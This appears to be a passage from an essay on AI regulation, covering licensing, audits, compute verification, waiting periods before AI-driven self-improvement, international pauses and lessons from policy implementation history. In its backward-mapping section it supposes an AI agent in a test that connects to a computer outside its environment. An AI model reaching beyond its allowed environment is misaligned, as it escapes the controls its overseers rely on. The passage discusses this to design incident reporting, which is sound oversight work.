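Governments also need AI specialists to carry out these policies, and few choose to work for one. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that a licensing scheme would also need a dedicated agency and agreed standards, which would take months or years to create.

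An election can quickly remove the political obstacle, and a single act of Congress can quickly supply the missing authority. The other two obstacles usually take longer to remove, because engineers have to develop and test a technique and an agency has to find and train its staff.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha and colleagues considered four popular proposals and found serious difficulties with all of them.

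| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Share information about a system with the public | Some information may be impossible to collect, and agencies need experts to verify the rest |
| Registration | Give regulators information about a system | The criteria may not match the risk, and developers may evade them |
| Licensing | Get government approval before developing or releasing a system | Agreed standards do not exist, and the cost may protect large companies from competition |
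| Auditing | Let auditors verify that a system meets the rules | Auditors lack uniform criteria and may depend on the companies that pay them |

A proposal can also fail because it is aimed at the wrong target. Guha and colleagues discuss fears that chatbots would help people make biological weapons. They compared a 2023 chatbot's answers with Wikipedia and found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. They suggested that tighter rules for laboratories might do more good than rules for chatbots. Their comparison is now out of date, but the argument about laboratories is more durable, since a person who gets dangerous advice from a model still needs equipment and materials.

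Other proposals have conflicting goals. For example, privacy rules have left some federal agencies without the race and sex data they need to check whether they treat people fairly.

Guha and colleagues recommended starting with incident reports and with private audits under government oversight. They favored incident reports because they need few staff and the government would learn from them which risks are real. For the audits, they pointed to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American companies, as a model. They preferred to strengthen existing agencies because a new "super-regulator" would have to take powers from other agencies or compete with them.

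They deliberately left political feasibility out of their analysis, but American states have since enacted the measures they favoured in 2023, among others. This may be because measures that need few officials and little new technology also tend to cost companies less, so fewer companies fight them.

### Which tools are still missing?

Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research. Governments were asking developers to test their models for many dangers, but no tests existed for a wide range of them. Researchers were unsure how well the existing tests measured what they were supposed to measure. There was also no robust way to stop language models from revealing personal data under attack, although all three governments had rules about privacy.

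Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) developed this into a research agenda in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They list the tools that governments lack, including ways to verify where a chip is, what a data centre is computing and which data a developer used for training. They do not claim that all these problems can be solved, and they warn that hardware for monitoring AI developers could help a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

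Researchers have since made some progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording evidence of what goes into and out of a cluster of AI chips. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and the code changes if anyone alters the data. The method does not need a processor that both the developer and the inspector trust, which is valuable when they are rival governments. Inspectors would still need other techniques to determine from this evidence whether the computation broke a rule.

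*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are for use. Most of the ready ones help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. Three of the mechanisms that a treaty would most need are still in research and development: on-chip meters that count operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. Governments therefore have better tools than in 2024, but still lack the ones they would need to trust a rival to comply with a treaty.

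### A way to compare options

The economist Richard Zeckhauser thought that analysts should consider a policy's chance of adoption as well as its benefits. In *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (1981), he reviewed ten major American environmental bills proposed between 1970 and 1977. Every bill that passed included some effort to soften the costs for the people it would hurt, and the bills that failed included less on average.

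Sponsors softened the costs by giving something to those who would lose, such as research grants for an affected state, by phasing the rules in, and by leaving it uncertain who would pay. Suppose companies lobby against a bill only if they expect it to cost them more than $100,000. A company that knows it will pay $200,000 will lobby. But if three companies each have a one-in-three chance of paying that amount, each expects to lose about $67,000, so none will lobby.

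Zeckhauser proposed multiplying a policy's benefits by its chance of adoption. He added that a fuller calculation would include the chance that an agency implements the law and the chance that it survives in court. A simple version is:

expected effect = chance of adoption × chance that officials carry it out if adopted × effect if they do

In an invented example, a strict rule would reduce risk by 100 units if carried out. It has a 0.1 chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 0.3 chance that officials carry it out, so its expected reduction is 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 units. A modest rule would reduce risk by only 20 units, but its chances are 0.6 and 0.7, so its expected reduction is 8.4 units. With those chances, the modest rule has the higher expected reduction as long as it would reduce risk by more than about 7 units if carried out.

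The ranking depends on how much partial safeguards can achieve and on what happens at the next political chance to change policy. If preventing a catastrophe requires the complete set of safeguards, the modest rule scores zero and the strict rule ranks higher.

Now suppose there will be two openings. A campaign can propose the strict rule both times, or the modest rule first and the strict one later. If a serious accident happens before the second opening, the strict rule's chance of adoption might rise to 0.6. But if the modest rule has already passed, legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem and refuse to do more. In that case, the campaign would have done better to propose the strict rule both times.

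The modest rule could also make the strict rule more likely to be adopted later, for example by creating an agency that collects evidence and asks for stronger powers. If passing the modest rule raised the strict rule's chance of later adoption from 0.1 to 0.3, starting with the modest rule would be the better plan, even if that rule did nothing to reduce risk itself.

| Assumption | Strict rule only | Modest rule first |
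|---|---|---|
| One opening, and half-measures help | 3 | 8.4 |
| One opening, and half-measures do nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Two openings, and the modest rule uses up the second | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| Two openings, half-measures do nothing, but the modest rule widens the second | 5.7 | 6.6 |

These scores leave out any harm done while campaigners wait for the second opening, and that harm could matter more than anything in the table. Zeckhauser expected that the best first step would usually be more modest if further steps were possible. But his models assume that gains last, and Colorado's AI Act shows that they may not.

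Zeckhauser warned that a law that is more likely to pass may be less likely to take effect. In the dam example, leaving the word "independent" undefined won 75 votes but then let the agency adopt a weak definition. Nobody has measured these chances for AI policies, so the formula is most useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about.

### Five options and four tests

The table shows how five options stood in early December 2026, mainly in the United States.

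| Option | Political opening | Legal authority | Way to check compliance | Body able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports | Three states have passed laws | Yes, in those states | Partial, since companies may not notice or report incidents | State offices, some of them new |
| Independent audits and evaluators inside companies | One state law, a federal bill and a voluntary accord | Illinois, for audits from 2028 | Partial, since auditors lack settled standards | Few experienced auditors |
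| Power to block training or release | A federal bill, but the president opposes strict rules | Would need Congress | Partial, since tests for danger are unreliable | Federal testing centre, with a small budget |
| Compulsory wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | A proposal from one company's chief executive | Would need Congress | Possible if evaluators can see internal use | None yet |
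| International pause or limit on computation | A hotline between the US and China for reporting incidents | Would need an agreement between states | Important tools still in development | None yet |

Several of these options appear in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He proposes federal legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader duty to pace development. Such a law would apply to both Anthropic and its competitors, and Amodei has a commercial interest in its terms. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

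### Frameworks and incident reports

This option comes closest to passing all four tests, because California, New York and Illinois have already enacted it. Amodei would go further by requiring a new risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

The doubt is about how much effect incident reporting would have. An incident report cannot prevent the incident it describes, but it may help prevent the next one, just as a laboratory can learn from records of small leaks. Supporters see this as a reason to start collecting reports early. People who expect the first serious loss of control to be irreversible have less reason to be satisfied with reports.

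### Audits and evaluators inside companies

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed plan for audits. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, describes duties that increase with a company's size. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have an auditor check every year that they follow it. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years, would also have to hire an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

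That organisation would judge whether the company's framework would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This judgement goes further than the Illinois audit but is harder to make, and Reuel and colleagues found that the tests assessors would need were often unreliable or missing.

Amuse on X worries that there will be too few licensed assessors and that new companies will run out of money waiting for one. The bill's size limits reduce this danger, because probably only a handful of companies would need a licensed assessor at first. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office examine the market for assessors every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer, by contrast, thinks private audits aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

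Amodei wants companies to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees so that they can verify that safety practices work as described. An evaluator who works at the company can follow decisions as people make them, while an auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei says the White House's AI accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily may end their access after an unwelcome report, which is an argument for requiring this access by law.

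### Power to block training or release

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems, WLRN reports. Amodei supports letting officials block internal training and use as well as public release, provided that they follow a defined procedure and avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

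In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that the government should have this power. But he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle whether a particular model is safe, so officials will have to make contested judgements under any procedure. He still prefers that to letting companies weigh the public's risk against their own profit.

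Officials who have to prove that a catastrophe is "imminent" may be unable to act until late, but letting them act on suspicion could lead them to stop harmless models. The bill tries to limit mistakes through administrative review and some access to the courts. Its success also depends on staff who can examine a model within days, and these would be hard to fund on the federal testing centre's present budget.

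The bill's sponsors offer companies something in return by overriding some state laws, as Zeckhauser would have expected. Amodei opposes broad pre-emption and wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. Their version would probably reduce risk more, but it would give companies less reason to accept the bill and so might make it less likely to pass.

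### A compulsory wait

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models. It ranges from routine help with code to a future in which each model designs its successor without human involvement. To stop companies from reaching that extreme, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. An agency could extend the period substantially.

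In a hypothetical example, a company must wait 60 days before using a new model that makes research 25% faster. The work it does in that time with the old model would have taken 48 days with the new one, so it loses 12 days. If ten successive models each bring the same improvement and the same wait, the company loses 120 days in total.

Two analyses give similar results for real AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not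 independent.

In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait would not gain that much time. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months. A wait that long would be much harder to get through Congress, though the agency might eventually reach it by using its power to extend the period.

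Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if Anthropic kept to it throughout, but that postponing the training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, argues that outsiders cannot verify either promise. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run. The 14-day rule also exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides what counts. The article accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company told investors about a similar delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

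Evaluators inside the company could solve part of this problem by checking records of who used the new model and for what. They would still have trouble with research that makes a model both safer and more capable. A compulsory wait would therefore be much weaker if Congress passed it without also requiring these evaluators, which is another of the five options.

### An international pause or limit

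Amodei describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research and development, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid falling behind.

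The main disagreement is over how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an agreement probably necessary. If a year or two were enough, the United States might manage without one.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports that second possibility. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would give them less to learn from, so the article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This estimate concerns a situation that has never occurred, and smuggled chips or stolen model weights could make it wrong.

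*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an agreement to slow AI development into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of verification such as chip tracking and inspections. It examines only the technical means, and only for specialised AI chips. A verification system that passed its tests could therefore still miss a developer who used consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors instead.

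Governments might also have to limit research, because better methods reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs. These limits would be harder to check than limits on chips, which inspectors can count, because a new idea may leave no physical trace until somebody uses it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments could check limits on research, and acknowledges that publishing these ways of checking could help people evade them.

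Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence without waiting for other countries. Casar argues that the law must ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). An American ban would not bind China, and enforcing it would require a way to recognise such a system before a company finished building it.

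Supporters of a pause can reply that a very large benefit justifies pursuing a small chance. Suppose a pause were worth 1,000 on the invented scale above, with a 0.02 chance of adoption and a 0.4 chance that governments carried it out. It would score 8, almost as much as the modest rule. But nobody can reliably distinguish a chance of 0.02 from 0.01 or 0.04, so the score could equally be 4 or 16, and the formula cannot settle the dispute. People who reject a pause because it is unlikely need to explain why the benefit is not large enough to compensate.

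### Feasibility changes

Zeckhauser thought that calling a measure politically feasible or infeasible was too simple. In 1976 the House Rules Committee killed two bills on strip mining despite general support in Congress. A year later another bill passed, on the fourth attempt, because a new administration favoured it and the industry had come to see regulation as inevitable.

AI policy has changed at a similar speed. In 2023, Guha and colleagues warned that licensing might be technically or institutionally infeasible. By late 2026, legislators had proposed a bipartisan bill that would license private assessors and let a cabinet member suspend AI development, and the White House had endorsed outside auditors through its accord. The endorsement is weaker than a law, but few people would have predicted even that in 2023.

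Support for a policy can disappear just as fast. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) reports that an early draft of Trump's June order included a 90-day review before release, and that the administration shelved it in May after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Four months later, Musk publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

Technical obstacles do not change with the news in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends early investment in on-chip meters, proof of training, verifiable claims about how developers use chips, and licences built into hardware. If governments start paying for this work only when they are ready to negotiate, the political opportunity may pass before the tools exist.

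## What keeps a policy close to its intent?

Even a policy that a government could adopt and carry out may lose its effect along the way. Since the 1970s, researchers have advised lawmakers on how to prevent this, and they have tested some of that advice.

### Six conditions and ten preconditions

Sabatier explains that lawmakers can address three of his and Mazmanian's six conditions when they write the law: clear objectives, a legal structure that encourages compliance, and a sound theory of what causes the problem, with enough power for officials to act on those causes. The other three (committed officials, lasting support and no upheaval) depend mostly on what happens later.

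Control over a problem's causes helps keep a policy close to its intent. In American air pollution policy, for example, officials were better at regulating car emissions than at reducing how far people drove, because they understood and controlled more of the factors that affect emissions.

The two most successful programmes Sabatier reviewed, California's coastal commissions (at least in their early years) and Britain's Open University, were also the best designed by these standards. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Sabatier and Mazmanian chose only seven of the 24 cases themselves, which limits the risk that they picked cases to suit their theory. But one or both of them analysed 14 of the 21 cases that Sabatier lists, and someone who knows that a programme succeeded may judge its design more favourably.

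In European higher education, Sabatier and a colleague found that moderately ambitious reforms did best, although most scholars had assumed that the less a reform changes, the easier it is to carry out. A Swedish scheme to admit more adults to universities changed so little that few people worked hard for it, while a German plan to reorganise all of higher education provoked too much resistance. The Open University was ambitious enough to attract committed supporters but left other universities mostly alone.

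Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn offered British policymakers a longer list. Its ten preconditions, as Hill and Hupe summarise them, fit into four groups.

| Group | Preconditions | With the dam rule |
|---|---|---|
| Means | No crippling outside constraints; enough time and money; the right combination of resources at each stage | The agency has engineers, vehicles and a legal budget in the same year |
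| Theory | A valid theory of cause and effect; few links between cause and effect | Inspections cover the drains, where most failures begin |
| Partners | One agency that depends little on others; complete agreement on objectives | The agency does not need the farm ministry's consent to order a repair |
| Control | Tasks specified in full and in order; perfect communication; perfect obedience | Every engineer knows the deadline and enforces it |

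No government could fully meet all ten conditions. Hogwood and Gunn were describing "perfect implementation", an idea that the political scientist Christopher Hood modelled on perfect competition in economics. The list is most useful for identifying in advance where a policy is likely to fail.

A policy on pain relief in British hospitals met some of the preconditions but not others. In 1990 the Royal College of Surgeons recommended that every major surgical hospital set up a service to treat pain after operations, and the government later endorsed the idea. By 2002 most hospitals had such a service in some form, but many were struggling to improve everyday care. HealthKnowledge's teaching text *Problems of Policy Implementation* describes a study of three hospitals that found several reasons: some staff did not agree that pain relief needed to improve, professions disagreed about whose job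 it was, and the hospitals lacked resources for the change.

### Backward mapping: an AI incident report

Lists like these start from the law and set out how it can control everyone below. In 1979 Richard Elmore proposed starting from the other end, a method he called backward mapping. The designer first describes what somebody has to do differently at the point where the problem occurs. She then works upwards, asking what each level of organisation can do to help and what it needs to do so, and drafts the law last.

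Suppose a policymaker wants AI developers to report safety incidents. An engineer sees in a test log that an AI agent has connected to a computer outside the test environment. The policy works only if the engineer tells somebody instead of just restarting the test. She has to recognise the connection as an incident, which is easier if the definition covers any unauthorised outside connection than if she must judge whether it made a catastrophe more likely. The report should take ten minutes to write, and it should not put her job at risk.

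Reporting deadlines also depend on somebody reading the logs. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. If so, a strict deadline starting at discovery would not have produced an earlier report.

The company's safety team must then save the logs, decide how serious the event is and, if necessary, stop the test. It needs the authority to do this even if that delays a product launch. The company also needs a reason to report doubtful cases. If the fine for not reporting is small and a report would bring bad publicity, its lawyers will probably interpret the definition narrowly.

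The report then reaches a state office. It can prevent another incident only if someone there understands it, asks for the logs and warns other developers with the same weakness. The office therefore needs technical staff who can respond quickly and a legal right to share what they learn.

Now the designer can write the statute. It should define incidents by events that an engineer can observe, include near misses, protect employees who report either, and require companies to keep their logs. It should also fund the office's technical staff and let them issue warnings.

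Compared with this design, California's SB 53 has gaps at the bottom of the chain. Its whistleblower protections might not cover this engineer, and it defines reportable theft very narrowly.

Backward mapping reveals such gaps, but policymakers still need the votes to close them. It also depends on starting with the right behaviour. If the most dangerous incidents leave nothing unusual in the logs, people at every level could do their jobs and still miss them.

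### Games and fixers

Eugene Bardach's *The Implementation Game* (1977) compares implementation to a set of games in which people compete for money, territory and an easier life. In "tokenism", an organisation makes a small, visible contribution and withholds the rest. In "piling on", groups see that a new programme is popular and add their own goals to it. In "not our problem", each agency insists that a difficult task belongs to another.

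Bardach advised lawmakers to write out scenarios of who will play which game before a law passes, and to design the law so that the worst moves don't benefit the players who make them. In the dam example, a lawmaker who expected tokenism from the owners would not let them satisfy the rule just by sending in a report.

Afterwards, someone powerful should keep "fixing" the game. Hill and Hupe point out that "fixing" here means both repairing something and coming rather close to cheating. Bardach's model for this role was Frank Lanterman, a Republican in the California State Assembly who helped write a 1967 law that limited the state's power to hold people in mental hospitals against their will. Lanterman spent the last part of his career on the reform. He took part in its daily administration, removed practical obstacles, influenced appointments and promoted further laws where the first had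 fallen short.

Few politicians have much reason to copy him. Hudson and colleagues observe that policymakers are more likely to get credit for passing a law than for avoiding problems with carrying it out. A fixer also needs time in office. Lanterman served in the Assembly for nearly 28 years, but Californians first elected since 2012 can spend at most 12 years in the legislature. Despite Lanterman's persistence, people still argue about whether the state ever paid for enough treatment outside hospitals.

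### Support for England's Care Act

A government can also organise help for the people carrying out a law, so that implementation depends less on one determined politician. The Care Act 2014 made the largest changes to English adult social care law in 60 years, and about 150 local councils had to carry them out. The Department of Health supported the councils through a programme it ran jointly with the national bodies that represent them and their directors of social care.

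Each council received £125,000, along with guidance, training materials and planning tools. Regional coordinators, many of whom had worked in local government, explained the rules to councils and told the department what was going wrong. Councils also had to complete six "stocktakes", in which they rated their own readiness.

Peckham, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *Policy success*, studied the programme's records and interviewed 11 people at national and regional level and 65 in six council areas. They concluded that the programme had helped councils prepare for the act. Interviewees particularly valued the coordinators, who knew the pressures on local managers and put councils in touch with others facing the same problems. Some of the central products were less useful. One trainer arrived before the details were settled and just read the guidance aloud.

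The stocktakes had two conflicting purposes. The department called them support, but many councils feared it would use the results to name and shame them. Some rated themselves as neither good nor bad to avoid attention, which made it harder to see which councils needed help.

Peckham and colleagues do not say that the programme made the act a success. The programme was designed to end at the legal deadlines, so it could prepare councils but not help them afterwards. Cuts to council budgets then left many services able to do little more than respond to crises, although the act was supposed to help people before they reached that point. In two small focus groups, carers and people who used the services said they had heard little about the changes.

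The study also had no comparison group, because every council was offered support. Hardly anyone opposed the Care Act, so training and coordinators might achieve much less with a company that understands a rule but would prefer not to follow it.

They may still help where officials are willing but unsure what to do. The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *Implementation-minded policy making* (2023), a review of research, advises governments to find out where a policy's purpose, aims or methods are ambiguous, and where the policy conflicts with local priorities and resources. It adds that governments can often make up later for work they skipped at the start, for example by consulting the people affected while planning delivery. This is useful for the EU countries that had not set up their AI authorities on time.

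### Do delivery units work?

A delivery unit is a small team, usually close to a prime minister or president, that tracks a few priorities, visits places where progress has stalled and reports back. Tony Blair's government set up Britain's best-known one in 2001. Hudson and colleagues cite a count of 25 countries with such units, but say it is far from clear how effective they have been. They also cite advice from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that a unit needs visible political backing and a tightly defined remit, and that weak units can create problems.

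Some of the best evidence comes from hospital waiting times, one of the British unit's priorities. England set strict targets and threatened the jobs of managers who missed them, while Scotland did not. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared the two countries in 2010 and found that waiting times fell more in England, with no sign that hospitals had neglected other care. Because the comparison tests the whole system of targets and threats, it cannot show how much the delivery unit contributed.

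Other targets from the same period encouraged cheating. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some ambulance services had altered their records to show they had reached patients within eight minutes. A delivery unit that relies on figures from the people it is judging may therefore see improvement that has not happened.

To catch problems earlier, Australia's 2014 guidelines required a full implementation plan for risky policies while officials were still drafting them. Hudson and colleagues found no evaluation of whether this had helped.

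### Sulphur dioxide trading

The American programme to reduce sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, largely achieved what its sponsors wanted. In 1990 Congress set out to cut the country's annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Most emissions came from coal-fired power stations. The programme began with the dirtiest of these in 1995 and covered nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel power stations from 2000. It was to limit their total emissions to 8.95 million tons a year by 2010.

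The government gave each power station allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Companies could buy, sell or save them. Suppose a station emits 10,000 tons a year and receives 7,000 allowances. Its owner can install equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, switch to cleaner coal or buy 3,000 allowances from a company that has cut its emissions more than it had to. Total emissions stay within the cap whichever option the owner chooses.

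Each station had to measure its emissions continuously and send the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If a monitor stopped working, the rules replaced the missing data with an estimate, which was deliberately high if the failure was long. This gave owners a reason to repair monitors quickly.

The penalty was automatic. An owner without enough allowances had to pay $2,000 for each ton not covered, a figure that rose with inflation, and give up the same number of allowances from the next year's supply. If allowances cost $150 each, the owner in the example could comply for $450,000. Doing nothing would cost at least $6 million, and the owner would also lose 3,000 of the next year's allowances.

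Officials made few decisions that anyone could lobby them about. Congress had listed the first stations and their allowances in the law. The EPA did not have to decide how each station should reduce its emissions or whether a fine was fair. Congress made concessions to coal states, mostly by dividing the allowances differently. This left the long-term cap intact, whereas dilution usually weakens the goal itself.

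Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, two economists who had promoted emissions trading, reviewed the results in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). Power stations' SO2 emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, a drop of 36%, while electricity generated from coal rose 25%. Nearly every owner complied. By 2007 emissions were below the final cap, three years early.

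Some power stations would have switched to low-sulphur coal without the programme, because deregulation of the railways had made it cheaper to carry that coal from Wyoming to the Midwest. The largest benefit was a reduction in early deaths, which had not been Congress's main aim. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts, and preventing these deaths turned out to be worth far more than the recovery of lakes and forests.

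### What could AI regulators copy?

AI regulators lack most of what made this programme work. Monitors can measure sulphur dioxide emissions, but no instrument measures the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe. Computing power is measurable, but it is an input, and the amount needed to produce a given dangerous ability keeps falling. Power companies also knew how to cut their emissions, while AI developers have no proven way to reduce many of the dangers that concern governments.

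Trading would also be unsuitable for catastrophic AI risk. Acid rain comes from the combined emissions of many sources, so extra cuts at one power station can largely make up for higher emissions at another. But if one AI developer releases a catastrophically dangerous model, another developer's caution does not cancel the harm.

Other features would be easier to borrow. Legislators could set automatic fines for breaching duties that are simple to check, such as filing a report on time, and make the fines larger than the savings from ignoring the duty. They could also copy the rule on broken monitors. If a developer had not tested a model for a dangerous ability, the law could presume that the model had it and require the matching safeguards, which would give the developer a reason to test. This would work only for abilities that can be tested for, and a careless developer might still choose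 a weak test.

### Safeguards that conflict

The sulphur programme's precision eventually became a weakness. Growing evidence that fine particles were killing people made a strong case for a much lower cap, but the cap was written into the statute and Congress did not pass a bill to change it. The EPA tried to force deeper cuts under its other powers, but a federal court ruled against its plan in 2008. The EPA's 2011 replacement restricted trading between states. By 2012 allowances were almost worthless, because other rules and cheap natural gas were keeping emissions well below the old cap.

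Vaguer wording might have let the agency adapt sooner. Weaver (2012) notes that leaving details open gives officials room to respond to experience, but that they can then lose a lot of time arguing about what the policy means. A legislature can instead set a precise threshold and let an agency change it, as the EU has done with its compute threshold. The rule then goes out of date more slowly, but companies get a second chance to weaken it. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting the agency tighten the threshold on its own but requiring a vote to relax it, though a threshold that had become too strict would then be hard to correct.

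Clearances create a similar conflict, because a policy that needs few agreements can start quickly, but opponents may be able to end it just as quickly. President Biden's order on AI needed no vote in Congress, and it lasted less than 15 months. Acid rain bills failed throughout the 1980s, but once the sulphur law passed, the same obstacles protected it from repeal. Supporters can partly escape this conflict with a policy that, like the sulphur law, is hard to pass and repeal but needs very few clearances to run from day to day. But the sulphur law's supporters had to wait ten years for it, which would be a serious drawback if the danger were growing quickly.

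Officials need discretion to correct mistakes in a plan, but they can also use it to make a rule ineffective, as the dam engineers gradually did with their extensions. The sulphur law let companies decide almost entirely how to reduce emissions, but gave them almost no say in how emissions were measured or how large the total could be. SB 53 gives AI developers much more freedom over the standard itself, since they write their own frameworks and choose many of the tests. As long as nobody can measure the risk directly, someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough, but legislators can decide whether that person works for the developer, an auditor or the state.
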